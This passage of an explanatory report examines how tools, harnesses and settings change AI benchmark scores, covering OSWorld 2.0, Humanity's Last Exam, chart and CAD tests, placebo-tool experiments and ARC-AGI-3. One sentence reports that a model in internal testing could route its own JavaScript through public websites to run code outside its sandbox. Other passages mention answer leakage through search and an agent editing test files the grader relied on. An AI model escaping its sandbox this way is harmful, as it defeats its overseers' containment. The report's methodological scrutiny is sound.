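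OpenAI's launch figure for Astra, 72.6 per cent, is 16.7 points below Anthropic's 89.3 for Fable 5.2. On version 2.1, with both models in the same table, the gap is 9.8 points. The rest of the difference comes from the change of version and perhaps of settings. Neither 72.6 nor 89.3 is the percentage of tasks finished. Fable 5.1 finished 41.7 per cent of tasks with a partial score of 77.9, which suggests that Fable 5.2 finishes considerably more than 41.7 per cent, but its partial score doesn't determine how many.

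Results for a single model can differ almost as much. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum reasoning effort with the same tool setting. The model finished 31.4 per cent of the tasks in one entry and 44.3 per cent in the other, with partial scores of 68.3 and 77.7. The entries may come from different releases of the benchmark, which the leaderboard doesn't label. Anthropic's figures for the August release, which Vellum repeats, fall between the two, with 39.6 per cent of tasks finished and a partial score of 75.4. A five-point lead over Opus 5 therefore means little unless both models ran on the same version of the benchmark with the same settings.

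The step budget can even change which model wins. These are binary completion rates from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, with the June models at their highest reasoning settings:

| Step budget | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| 300 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 500 | 13.0 | 13.9 |

GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per task, so a higher step limit made little difference to it. Opus 4.7 averaged 318, and the 150-step limit cut off many of its attempts. GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 sent one at a time in these runs. When Yuan and colleagues let Opus 4.7 group its actions too, its completion rate with a 500-step limit rose to 18.2 per cent. The effect of a step limit therefore depends partly on how the harness groups actions, and a limit on time or money might produce a different ranking.

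### StateAct

A more thorough redesign of the harness can change the result even with the same model. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Salesforce in which the main agent uses code to read and change the program state behind the display, rather than operating the screen. To find a total in a spreadsheet, for example, it opens the file and reads the cell. This also shows whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number, which a screenshot may not reveal.

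The main agent passes a job to a separate screen-operating agent only when code isn't enough, such as for dragging an object across a canvas. Another agent checks the saved result before the task ends. It sees the original request and the machine, but not the main agent's account of its work.

With Claude Opus 4.8 in all these roles, StateAct completed 26.9 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 20.6 per cent for the same model in the standard harness. The partial score rose from 54.8 to 61.6 per cent, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The increase in fully completed tasks was only about seven, so some of it could be luck, but the saving is too large to be explained that way. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct completed 78.4 per cent and the standard harness 77.3 per cent.

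With only a command line, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 45.9 per cent, lower than its score when it worked from screenshots.

An announcement on the *StateAct* page at Hugging Face makes a much bigger claim, that SFR-CUA, Salesforce's own model with 31 billion parameters, leapt from 7.6 to 43.2 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. Both are partial scores. SFR-CUA scored 7.6 per cent by itself, but in the system that scored 43.2 per cent, Opus 4.8 was the main agent and SFR-CUA operated the screen only when Opus called it. Opus 4.8, the larger model, scored 54.8 per cent alone in the standard harness without StateAct, so the combined system did worse.

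Replacing Opus 4.8 with SFR-CUA as StateAct's screen operator lowered the partial score by 18.4 points, from 61.6 to 43.2. That drop is surprisingly large, because the version with Opus 4.8 used its screen operator in only 28 of the 108 tasks. If the swap affected only those tasks, their scores would have had to fall by 71 points on average. The weaker operator may have disrupted other tasks too, or the runs may have differed for other reasons. On four other benchmarks, mostly with shorter tasks, the swap changed the score by less than three points.

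The StateAct experiments also suggest that many errors remain even when a model has clearer access to a computer's data. Yang and colleagues classified the 79 tasks that their Opus system didn't complete perfectly, and found that wrong values and misread instructions were the main cause in 38. The checking agent was good at detecting that a file was missing or that an application had saved only eight of 14 calendar events. But it had no list of correct answers, and it tended to interpret the source material the same way as the main agent. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it.

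## The same model with and without tools

A chat-only model would score zero on OSWorld and AutomationBench however much it knew, so calculating the gain from tools adds no information beyond the score with tools. Testers can still compare one set of tools with another, as in the StateAct experiments.

The gain from tools is informative when the model can give a complete answer in text without them, as it can on exam questions and BrowseComp. GPT-4o's very low BrowseComp score without a browser shows how few of the answers it could recall or work out. A zero on OSWorld without tools would show only that the model couldn't operate the computer.

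Bug fixing is a borderline case because a chat-only model can't open a project's files, but a tester can paste some of them into the context window, as in the SWE-agent experiments. Better-chosen files would probably have raised the chat-only model's score, and the measured gain from the same tools would then have been smaller.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025, has 2,500 questions, some with images, across dozens of subjects. One published question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, subject experts around the world wrote the questions, which are multiple-choice or short-answer. Each has a known answer that is easy to verify but that a quick web search won't find.

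A model can attempt every question from memory and reasoning alone. In the with-tools condition, Anthropic gives Claude web search, a tool that reads web pages, and code execution. Claude can call the other tools from inside a program it writes, for instance to run twenty searches in a loop. With or without tools, Claude may use up to a million tokens per question, and another Claude model grades the answers.

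HLE's questions are public, so a search could turn up the answers. To prevent this, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE in search results and in the page reader. Claude Opus 5 then reviews every transcript for answers that came from such a site, and Anthropic marks the confirmed cases as wrong. Leaks on the scale Han and colleagues measured in 2025 would add less than half a point to a total score.

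For the Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic also limited the page reader to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. Internal testing had shown that a model free to make up addresses could send its own JavaScript through public websites, which would run the code outside the sandbox.

### Points gained and errors removed

The table shows nine models in order of their scores without tools. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 come from a comparison by R&D World. The results for Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on that model's abilities and safety. The system card for Fable 5.1 gives the figures for both Fable models and Opus 5. The other four pairs of scores come from a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

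| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Points gained | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
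| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10.5 |

The last column allows for the fact that a better model has fewer errors left to fix. If N is the percentage score without tools and T the score with them, then

share of errors removed = (T − N) / (100 − N)

Without tools, GPT-5.5 gets 58.6 per cent of the questions wrong. Tools raise its score by 10.8 points, which is 18.4 per cent of the questions it missed. On 2,500 questions, that is a net gain of 270 out of 1,465 wrong answers. Fable 5.1 gets 39.1 per cent wrong without tools, and tools raise its score by 4.1 points. That is 10.5 per cent of the questions it missed, or roughly 100 out of 980. Both gains are net because a model can also get questions wrong with tools that it would have got right without them. Finding those questions would require comparing which ones each model solved with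 and without tools.

Differences of about a point in the gain from tools mean little. Anthropic first reported that Opus 5 scored 56.3 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them, a gain of 8.4 points, but the figures in the Fable 5.1 card give a gain of 7.0 points. The restricted page reader may have caused some of the drop, and chance may have caused the rest.

The score without tools also depends on how testers handle refusals. Fable models have safety filters that block some questions on biology and other sensitive subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the HLE questions in an independent test and scored 53 per cent. If the testers counted the refusals as wrong, Fable 5 was right on about 58 per cent of the questions it answered, which is close to Anthropic's figure without tools. Artificial Analysis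 had Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused, and measured 55.5 per cent. These scores differ by up to about five points, almost as much as the six points Fable 5 gained from tools.

The newest models are missing from the table because their developers' main comparisons give only one of the two scores. Anthropic lists 74.2 per cent with tools for Fable 5.2 and no score without them. If tools removed between 10.5 and 18.4 per cent of its errors, as they did for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5, its score without tools would be between about 68 and 71 per cent. That is only a guess from older models. Fable 5.1 scored 65.6 per cent with tools in the same comparison, 8.6 points lower than Fable 5.2, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from better searching.

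OpenAI likewise gives only a with-tools HLE score for GPT-6 Astra, 57.2 per cent. Fable 5.1 scored higher without tools, even though Astra beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. A high HLE score with tools may therefore reflect a model's existing knowledge more than its skill with tools.

### Why the gain shrinks on HLE

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.7 points more than Fable 5.1's, partly because Fable 5.1 had fewer errors to fix. If tools had removed 18.4 per cent of Fable 5.1's errors, as they did for GPT-5.5, it would have gained 7.2 points. The smaller number of errors therefore accounts for 3.6 of the 6.7 points. The other 3.1 points need a different explanation, because tools also removed a smaller share of Fable 5.1's errors.

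The newer model may already know what the older one had to look up. If so, the first errors to disappear are on questions that search can answer, and the questions it still gets wrong are hard for other reasons. This explanation fits the scores, which rose by 19.5 points without tools but only 12.8 with tools between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1.

Some of that knowledge may come from pages that discuss HLE's questions, since Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, more than a year after the exam's release. Anthropic's blocklist keeps such pages out of searches, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. A memorised answer raises the score without tools but doesn't make the model any better at the subject, and it makes the gain from tools look smaller.

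Faulty questions could also hold the gain down, since no tool helps with a question whose official answer is wrong. Physicists found plenty to fix in CritPt, a test of 71 research problems, where Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements that were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. HLE's error rate may be quite different, but its scores limit how much faulty questions can explain. For tools to have removed the same share of *fixable* errors from GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1, about 27 per cent of the questions would have to be impossible to get right:

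10.8 / (58.6 − 27.2) ≈ 4.1 / (39.1 − 27.2) ≈ 34 per cent

No model could then score above about 73 per cent unless it had memorised wrong answers or guessed them. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2. Faulty questions may account for some of the decline, but probably not all of it.

The tools may also be poorly suited to the questions that remain. The exam's writers tried to write questions that a quick search couldn't answer, and a calculator won't help a model that misunderstands a question about topology. Token limits could matter too. Mythos Preview and Opus 5 had almost the same score without tools, but Mythos Preview gained slightly more from them. Anthropic let Mythos Preview use up to three million tokens per question, with summaries to make room in the context window, while Opus 5 had one million and no summaries.

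Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Opus 4.8 without tools and also gained less from them, so a model's gain must depend on how well it uses its tools as well as on how strong it is without them.

### Charts and machine parts

Tools still make an enormous difference on some tests. In Opus 5's system card, their effect differs sharply between two tests of precise work with images and two that mostly involve reading and reasoning. All four rows below are for Opus 5.

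| Test | No tools | With tools | Points gained | Share of shortfall removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 29.6 | 83.0 | 53.4 | 75.9 |
| BenchCAD | 36.6 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 71.8 |
| GDP.pdf | 83.4 | 85.5 | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| ArXivMath | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer according to how precisely a person can read that kind of chart. With tools, the model can crop the image and write code to analyse it.

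Take a Kaplan–Meier chart, which shows the percentage of patients still alive as time passes. A model without tools has to judge the height of the curve by eye. With code, it can find that the 0 per cent mark is at pixel row 900, the 100 per cent mark at row 100, and the curve at row 412 (invented numbers). It then calculates

(900 − 412) / (900 − 100) × 100 = 61 per cent

The model knew how to read the chart all along, and the code let it measure the height accurately enough to pass.

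In the BenchCAD task, the model sees a machine part from several angles and has to write a program that builds the same shape in three dimensions. The grader splits space into small cubes, counts the cubes inside both shapes, and divides by the number inside at least one of them. If two shapes have 100 cubes each and share 80, the score is 80 / 120, or 0.67. (The table multiplies these scores by 100.) Without tools, the model has to submit its program without seeing the result. With a container and standard code libraries, the model can build the part, compare it with the pictures and correct errors such as a hole that is too wide, much as models in AutoformBench corrected their proofs after running Lean.

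On both tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than with thinking alone, at the same or lower cost, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of running code from the effect of being able to look again and revise, as the control experiment by Koplow and colleagues did for hidden-rule problems.

GDP.pdf, also from Surge AI, tests whether models can work with long professional documents, such as tables of drug doses or contracts with nested exhibits. The model has the documents in its context window even without tools, so the container and cropping tool only give it another way to look at them. ArXivMath tests whether models can find the final answers to problems taken from recent mathematics papers. Opus 5 attempted 49 problems four times each, so a gain of 0.5 points is one more correct answer out of 196.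 Without tools, it got only 18 answers wrong. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Opus 5 got full marks without tools, so tools couldn't have raised its score.

Running code made a huge difference on Koplow and colleagues' longer math problems, where the method was simple but the bookkeeping was complicated. It helped less on ArXivMath, presumably because the hard part there is finding the argument.

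The two measures of tool gain, points added and share of errors removed, can move in opposite directions from one Claude model to another. Anthropic reports that on Chartography, tools raised Opus 4.8's score from 17.0 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of 58.0 points, and Fable 5.1's from 42.6 to 86.2 per cent, a gain of 43.6 points. But tools removed 70 per cent of Opus 4.8's errors and 76 per cent of Fable 5.1's. Tools were at least as useful to the stronger model, which gained fewer points because it had fewer errors to begin with. On HLE, however, both measures fell.

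BenchCAD shows that the difference between two models can also grow when they are given tools. Without tools, Fable 5 scored 0.376 and Opus 5 scored 0.366. With tools, Fable 5 scored 0.675 and Opus 5 scored 0.821. A tester who saw only the scores without tools would have expected the two models to do equally well in a real design program.

Since then, models have become much better at reading charts unaided. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post from November, mentions improved vision. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 73.4 per cent on Chartography without tools, compared with 44.8 for Fable 5.1. Even a perfect score with tools would add only 26.6 points, half of what Opus 5 gained. The gain would be smaller probably because the model can do more of the work by itself.

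### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points on one test may be harder to achieve than a gain of thirty on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a common unit. They asked how much more compute a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the tool. The calculation has four steps:

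1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the tool.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the tool would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

If a search tool improves a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Steps 1 and 3 assume efficient training, because wasted compute would distort the ratio.

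Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, looking for cases in which a model with a tool beat a larger model without one. Each case gives a lower bound on how much extra training compute would match the tool's benefit. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The researchers estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so matching the tools' benefit on those tests would take more than a 20-fold increase. On question answering, they compared Toolformer with OPT, which was trained with about seven times as much compute.

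| System | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% |
| WebGPT | more than 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% |
| Retrieval of similar text | more than 43 on one test of predicting the next word, less on others | under 3.3% |

The small amount of compute required was a large part of the argument. Teaching a model to use a browser took about one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the model in the first place, so people who could never afford to train a frontier model could still improve one.

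The ratios are easy to overinterpret. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as twenty times the training compute would, yet do nothing for its translation, whereas a larger training run tends to improve almost everything. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. The gain also depends on the model's size and family.

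Toolformer's figure doesn't isolate the effect of its tools either. Even with its tool calls blocked, Toolformer slightly outscored GPT-3 on the ASDiv arithmetic problems, so it would have passed the test for "more than 20" without a calculator. The estimate is fair for the extra training and tools combined, but comparing Toolformer's own scores with and without tool calls gives better evidence of what the tools did.

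Similar estimates for the models of 2026 would require figures for their training compute, which the leading laboratories generally don't publish. A rougher method is to find a later model that matches, without tools, an older model's score with them. On HLE, Opus 4.8 scored 57.9 per cent with tools and Fable 5 scored 57.8 without them, so adding tools to Opus 4.8 raised the score about as much as switching to Fable 5. On Chartography, Opus 4.8 scored 75.0 per cent with tools, higher than any model in Anthropic's November comparison scored without them, including Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. On ArXivMath, tools gave Opus 5 one extra correct answer, so the compute-equivalent gain would be close to 1.

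## Whether the tools explain the gain

When a model scores higher with tools on Chartography, the tools plausibly supplied something it lacked, since code can measure a curve that the model would otherwise judge by eye. This explanation is weaker elsewhere, because a system with tools usually differs from one without them in other ways too.

Developers often train a model further to use tools well, and that training can help by itself, as it did with Toolformer's arithmetic. Tools also give a model more turns, and so more tokens and more chances to revise. They may come with a new harness that has better instructions or a longer memory. And sometimes the model already had the answer, so the tool call made no difference.

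*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unnecessary tool call. An agent has to say what a glove in a photo of street food is made of. Before answering, it writes and runs a Python program that only reloads and displays the same photo, without cropping or enlarging it. A model with no tools answers correctly on its first attempt.

### Which problems need the tools

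The tool gain is a net figure:

tool gain = problems solved only with tools − problems solved only without them

A gain of five problems in 100 could mean five added and none lost, or 25 added and 20 lost. To tell these apart, a tester has to compare which problems the model gets right in each condition.

Guo and colleagues did this for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two small open agents that write code to crop images, enlarge them or calculate from them. They used five conditions:

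1. **Tools on.** The agent runs as its developers released it.
2. **Tools off.** The same agent runs with a prompt that forbids code and asks it to reason in text.
3. **Text-only training.** A separate model with 7 billion parameters learns from the same pool of material as DeepEyesV2, but never sees a tool call. A larger model rewrote the worked solutions to take the tool steps out.
4. **Call only.** The agent's tool call stays in the context window, but an empty placeholder replaces the result.
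5. **Result only.** The result stays in the context window, but the call that produced it is gone.

On 15 sets of questions about photos, printed text, charts and mathematics, DeepEyesV2 scored higher with tools than without them on six and lower on nine. Thyme scored higher with tools on nine, mostly by less than a point, and lower on four. DeepEyesV2 also generated more tokens per question with tools, an average of 445 compared with 413 without them.

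Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2 per cent could also be solved by the same agent without tools or by the text-only model. For Thyme the figure was 96.0 per cent.

A large overlap doesn't by itself show that tools are useless. If one model scores N without tools and T with them, the overlap can't exceed N / T. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9 without tools and 65.0 with them, so the overlap could be as high as 94 per cent even though tools raised its score. On Chartography, Opus 5 scored 29.6 without tools and 83.0 with them, so the overlap could be at most 36 per cent. Guo and colleagues also counted a problem as solvable without tools if either of two models solved it, which raises the overlap.

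The stronger evidence is that the tools did about as much harm as good. On the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, Guo and colleagues compared its answers with those it gave with tools off:

| Outcome | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.3 |
| Wrong both times | 29.0 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 |

Thyme's figures need more caution because Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2. Even when it had tools, Thyme didn't use them on most questions, so a 96 per cent overlap is unsurprising.

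The call-only condition helps to explain the cases where tools did seem to matter. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 83.3 per cent with tools off and 88.1 with tools on. With its calls in place but their results blank, it scored 87.1, keeping about four-fifths of the gain. Writing the code may have helped the agent organise its reasoning, or the prompt that forbade code may have put it at a disadvantage because it had been trained to write code. With the results but not the calls, it scored only 80.2. By contrast, Thyme's answers changed least when it kept the results, but the differences were small.

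Some tool calls probably helped. Another model read the transcripts and picked out those in which a tool gave DeepEyesV2 new, correct information that it then used. DeepEyesV2 had also solved 59.7 per cent of those problems with tools off, so the information may have been necessary for only the other 40 per cent or so.

These results come from two small agents and from questions that a model can often answer just by looking at the image. They don't carry over to tasks that need long calculations. In Koplow and colleagues' execution-control experiment, models that could write the right program but not run it did no better than guessing.

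### Placebo tools

Drug trials give some patients a placebo to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a pill. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, applied the same idea to tools. The model read a bug report or feature request and had to find the functions in a project that a programmer would need to change. An attempt succeeded if the model's first ten suggestions included all of those functions.

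In the basic setup, the model could list files, read them and search them for exact text. The full setup added an index that finds code by meaning, and a graph of which parts of the program contain, import or call which others. The placebo setup offered tools with the same names, descriptions and output format as the added ones, but the placebo tools returned random functions from the same project.

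The comparison splits the gain into two parts:

real − basic = (real − placebo) + (placebo − basic)

The last term is the effect of having extra tools to call, whatever they return. It includes any benefit from longer outputs or from seeing function names in a format the model can copy. The term before it is the effect of the information the tools return, because the model, task, prompt and turn limit are the same in both setups. Better training can't explain the difference, since the parameters don't change.

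Bellam set the hypotheses and success criteria before drawing the 500 test tasks, and ran each model five times in each setup. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model | Basic tools | Full tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9 | 16.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4 | 21.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 22.5 | 6.8 |
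| Qwen3-14B | 28.2 | 35.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8 | 25.4 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6 | 22.7 | 1.2 |

The gains for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 12B didn't pass the statistical test set in advance, though the Qwen3-32B result narrowly missed. Gemma 4 12B submitted no answer in more than half its attempts, so its result is weak evidence about the tools.

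The real tools beat the placebo for every model except Gemma 4 12B. For most models, the placebo scored almost the same as the basic tools, so the information accounted for nearly all of the gain. The placebo's random results lowered the scores of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B by 2.0 points and Gemma 4 E2B by 4.4. Qwen3-1.7B's overall gain of 7.7 points combines a 9.7-point gain from the information with a 2.0-point loss from having more tools.

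### A small model with tools against a large one without

Developers of such tools hope that a small, cheap model can use them to do a large model's work. Bellam tested this on 1,250 tasks by comparing Qwen3-4B with the full tools and Qwen3-32B with the basic ones. The small model scored 4.6 points lower. Bellam had decided in advance that a gap within five points would be good enough, but the range of plausible values extended beyond five, so the study couldn't show that the small model met that standard. The gap also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 0.4 points with one version to 7.4 with another.

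With the full tools, the output included every function that needed changing in 61 per cent of Qwen3-4B's attempts, about as often as for the larger Qwen3-32B with the basic tools (63 per cent). But the smaller model was worse at recognising the right functions when they appeared.

In a follow-up experiment, Bellam measured this directly by starting each attempt with a scripted text search. The results either included the right functions among random ones or contained only random ones. Including the right functions raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 6.9 points, Qwen3-4B's by 16.4 and Qwen3-32B's by 21.4. Qwen3-32B made better use of the right functions when they were shown, but it had gained least from the real tools because it usually found the code without them.

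Other changes to the setup altered the gain. When Qwen3-32B had only a plain shell for exploring the project, the gain from the added tools was 10.2 points instead of 2.6, because the model found less of the code by itself. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before acting, its gain fell from 10.1 points to 5.2, so extra reasoning seems to have replaced part of what the tools provided. Most of the benefit came from the index that finds code by meaning, and the graph added nothing measurable to it for eight of the nine models. That index relies on another small neural network, so part of the gain Bellam measured came from a second model.

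The study is good evidence that the tools' content caused the gain on this task. It doesn't test whether the models could then fix the bugs, and its largest model is far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

### Removing and adding tools

Removing tools is a simpler way to learn what each one contributes. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 209 tasks that start from realistic photos, screenshots or diagrams. In one, the agent has to match a floor across several photos, look up the product and calculate the cost of covering a room. The researchers removed tools by type. In one setup the agent could search for text and images and read web pages, and in another it could only process images with code. The table shows how many tasks each model solved, calculated from the published percentages.

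| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 37 |
| Search only | 55 | 28 |
| Image processing only | 42 | 36 |
| None | 38 | 28 |

Gemini gained mainly from search and Claude mainly from image processing, so a tool's contribution depends on the model using it. Su and colleagues suggest that Gemini could already read the photos well enough to search for the right things. Results with the best single type of tool and with the full set differed by only one or two tasks, which is too few to show that the second type added anything.

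The choice of tasks also affects the result. Su and colleagues discarded tasks that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could solve without tools, which should make tools look more necessary. Gemini 3 Pro still solved 38 tasks without tools, two-thirds as many as it solved with all the tools.

Extra attempts can also raise scores on this benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash solved 21.1 per cent of the tasks in one attempt with tools, and 30.6 per cent when it made 16 attempts and chose the one it rated best. That increase is slightly larger than the one Gemini 3 Pro gained from having tools. If researchers give the version with tools more attempts, they could easily credit the tools with an improvement of this size that came from the extra attempts.

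Adding a tool can also lower a score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, built a harness that revises its own instructions and tools after analysing failed attempts at fixing bugs. It almost never created new tools. To find out whether tools were unnecessary or just hard for it to create, the researchers supplied one that detects duplicated code, on tasks where it might help. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially scored 11.1 per cent. After the harness revised itself, the score was 22.2 per cent without the tool and 9.3 per cent with it.

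Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to competition for steps and attention. The harness's rounds of revision went to fitting the tool in when they could have added useful rules. The experiment used one model and one programming language, and the scores match 6, 12 and 5 successes in 54 attempts, so chance may have played a large part. But tools that a model didn't need have done harm in other cases too. Random results hurt two of Bellam's models, and web search made some models' estimates of population statistics worse.

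Rules like those the duplicate-finding tool displaced can raise scores far more than a typical tool does. In the main C++ tests, Haiku had little more than a shell, and its score rose from 12.9 to 87.1 per cent after the harness revised its own guidance. Many of Haiku's original fixes were correct, but it had also edited test files that the grader later needed to change, and the conflict made the whole attempt fail. An instruction to leave those files alone solved the problem. If the researchers had added a new tool along with that instruction, a before-and-after comparison would have made the tool look extremely effective.

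### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

A harness can have a large effect even when it adds no tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

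| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

More computation doesn't explain the gain. Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter, and the full test at maximum effort cost about $17,300 instead of $26,100.

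OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains what the settings do. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed it to keep the reasoning and to use compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting. It has a commercial interest in promoting its own software, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found a large effect.

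If a tester had given Astra a code interpreter in the provider adapter and compared the result with the standard harness, they could have credited the interpreter with a 37-point gain, even though the adapter alone raises the score to 99.9 per cent. Published systems often combine changes in this way. StateAct, for example, changed the tools, the division of work and the final check together, so we can't tell from its total score how much each change contributed.

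The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists its score of 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7. Astra is still far ahead, but the gap in the launch table combines the effects of the harness and the model.

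### Controls for a tool-gain claim

A convincing claim that tools caused a gain needs controls for the other explanations:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Run the same model with its tools off | A better or more highly trained model caused the gain |
| Train a similar model on the same material without tool calls | The training material caused the gain, or the model does badly without tools only because it learned to rely on them |
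| Keep the instructions, memory and step limit the same | The harness caused the gain |
| Allow equal tokens and attempts, or report scores at several budgets | Extra computation or extra chances caused the gain |
| Replace the tool's output with random content in the same format | Having more tools, more turns or a format to copy caused the gain |
| Keep the call but withhold the result | Writing the call was enough |
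| Compare solved sets over repeated runs | The model could already solve the same problems, or the difference was luck |
| Use new tasks and block pages that contain the answers | The tool found a leaked answer |

Repeated runs matter because results vary by chance. In Bellam's study, this variation made up 65 to 93 per cent of the variance in the task-by-task differences from a single run. Comparisons of which problems a model solves with and without tools are especially vulnerable, because a model that solves a problem half the time will often appear to need a tool for it. A tester can check for this by running the model twice with tools and counting the problems it solves only once. If that number is as large as the number it solves only with tools, the tools may have added nothing.

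Anthropic's comparisons on Humanity's Last Exam meet several of these conditions, including equal token limits and blocked pages. But Anthropic publishes only total scores, not which questions the model solved, and doesn't test placebo tools. A developer deciding when to let Fable 5.1 search would want to know how many questions it solved only with tools and how many only without them.

Tasks that a chat-only model can't do at all, such as filing the Barcelona passenger's claim, need fewer controls. The controls matter again when a company says its new browser tool files more claims than the old one.

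## How much practical work tool-using models complete

The delayed passenger from Barcelona needs the claim to be correct and the airline to pay it, regardless of whether the browser tool or the model's own knowledge got it filed. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to results like this, because a benchmark task differs from a job.

The requirements of a benchmark task are set before the agent starts. This is true even in OSWorld 2.0, where agents have to search for rules and receipts but the checkpoints already exist. In practical work, a client may ask for a brochure that looks "more modern" and work out what that means only after seeing a draft. The client also sets the standard of quality, and can reject a brochure that contains everything in the brief because it looks amateurish. Failure can also do more harm than in a benchmark, where it costs the tester little more than the computing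 bill. A failed job can miss a deadline or send a customer the wrong figure, and somebody has to notice the mistake before anyone can fix it.

Jobs are easier in one respect, since a worker can usually ask what the client wants. AutomationBench doesn't allow questions.

### The Remote Labor Index

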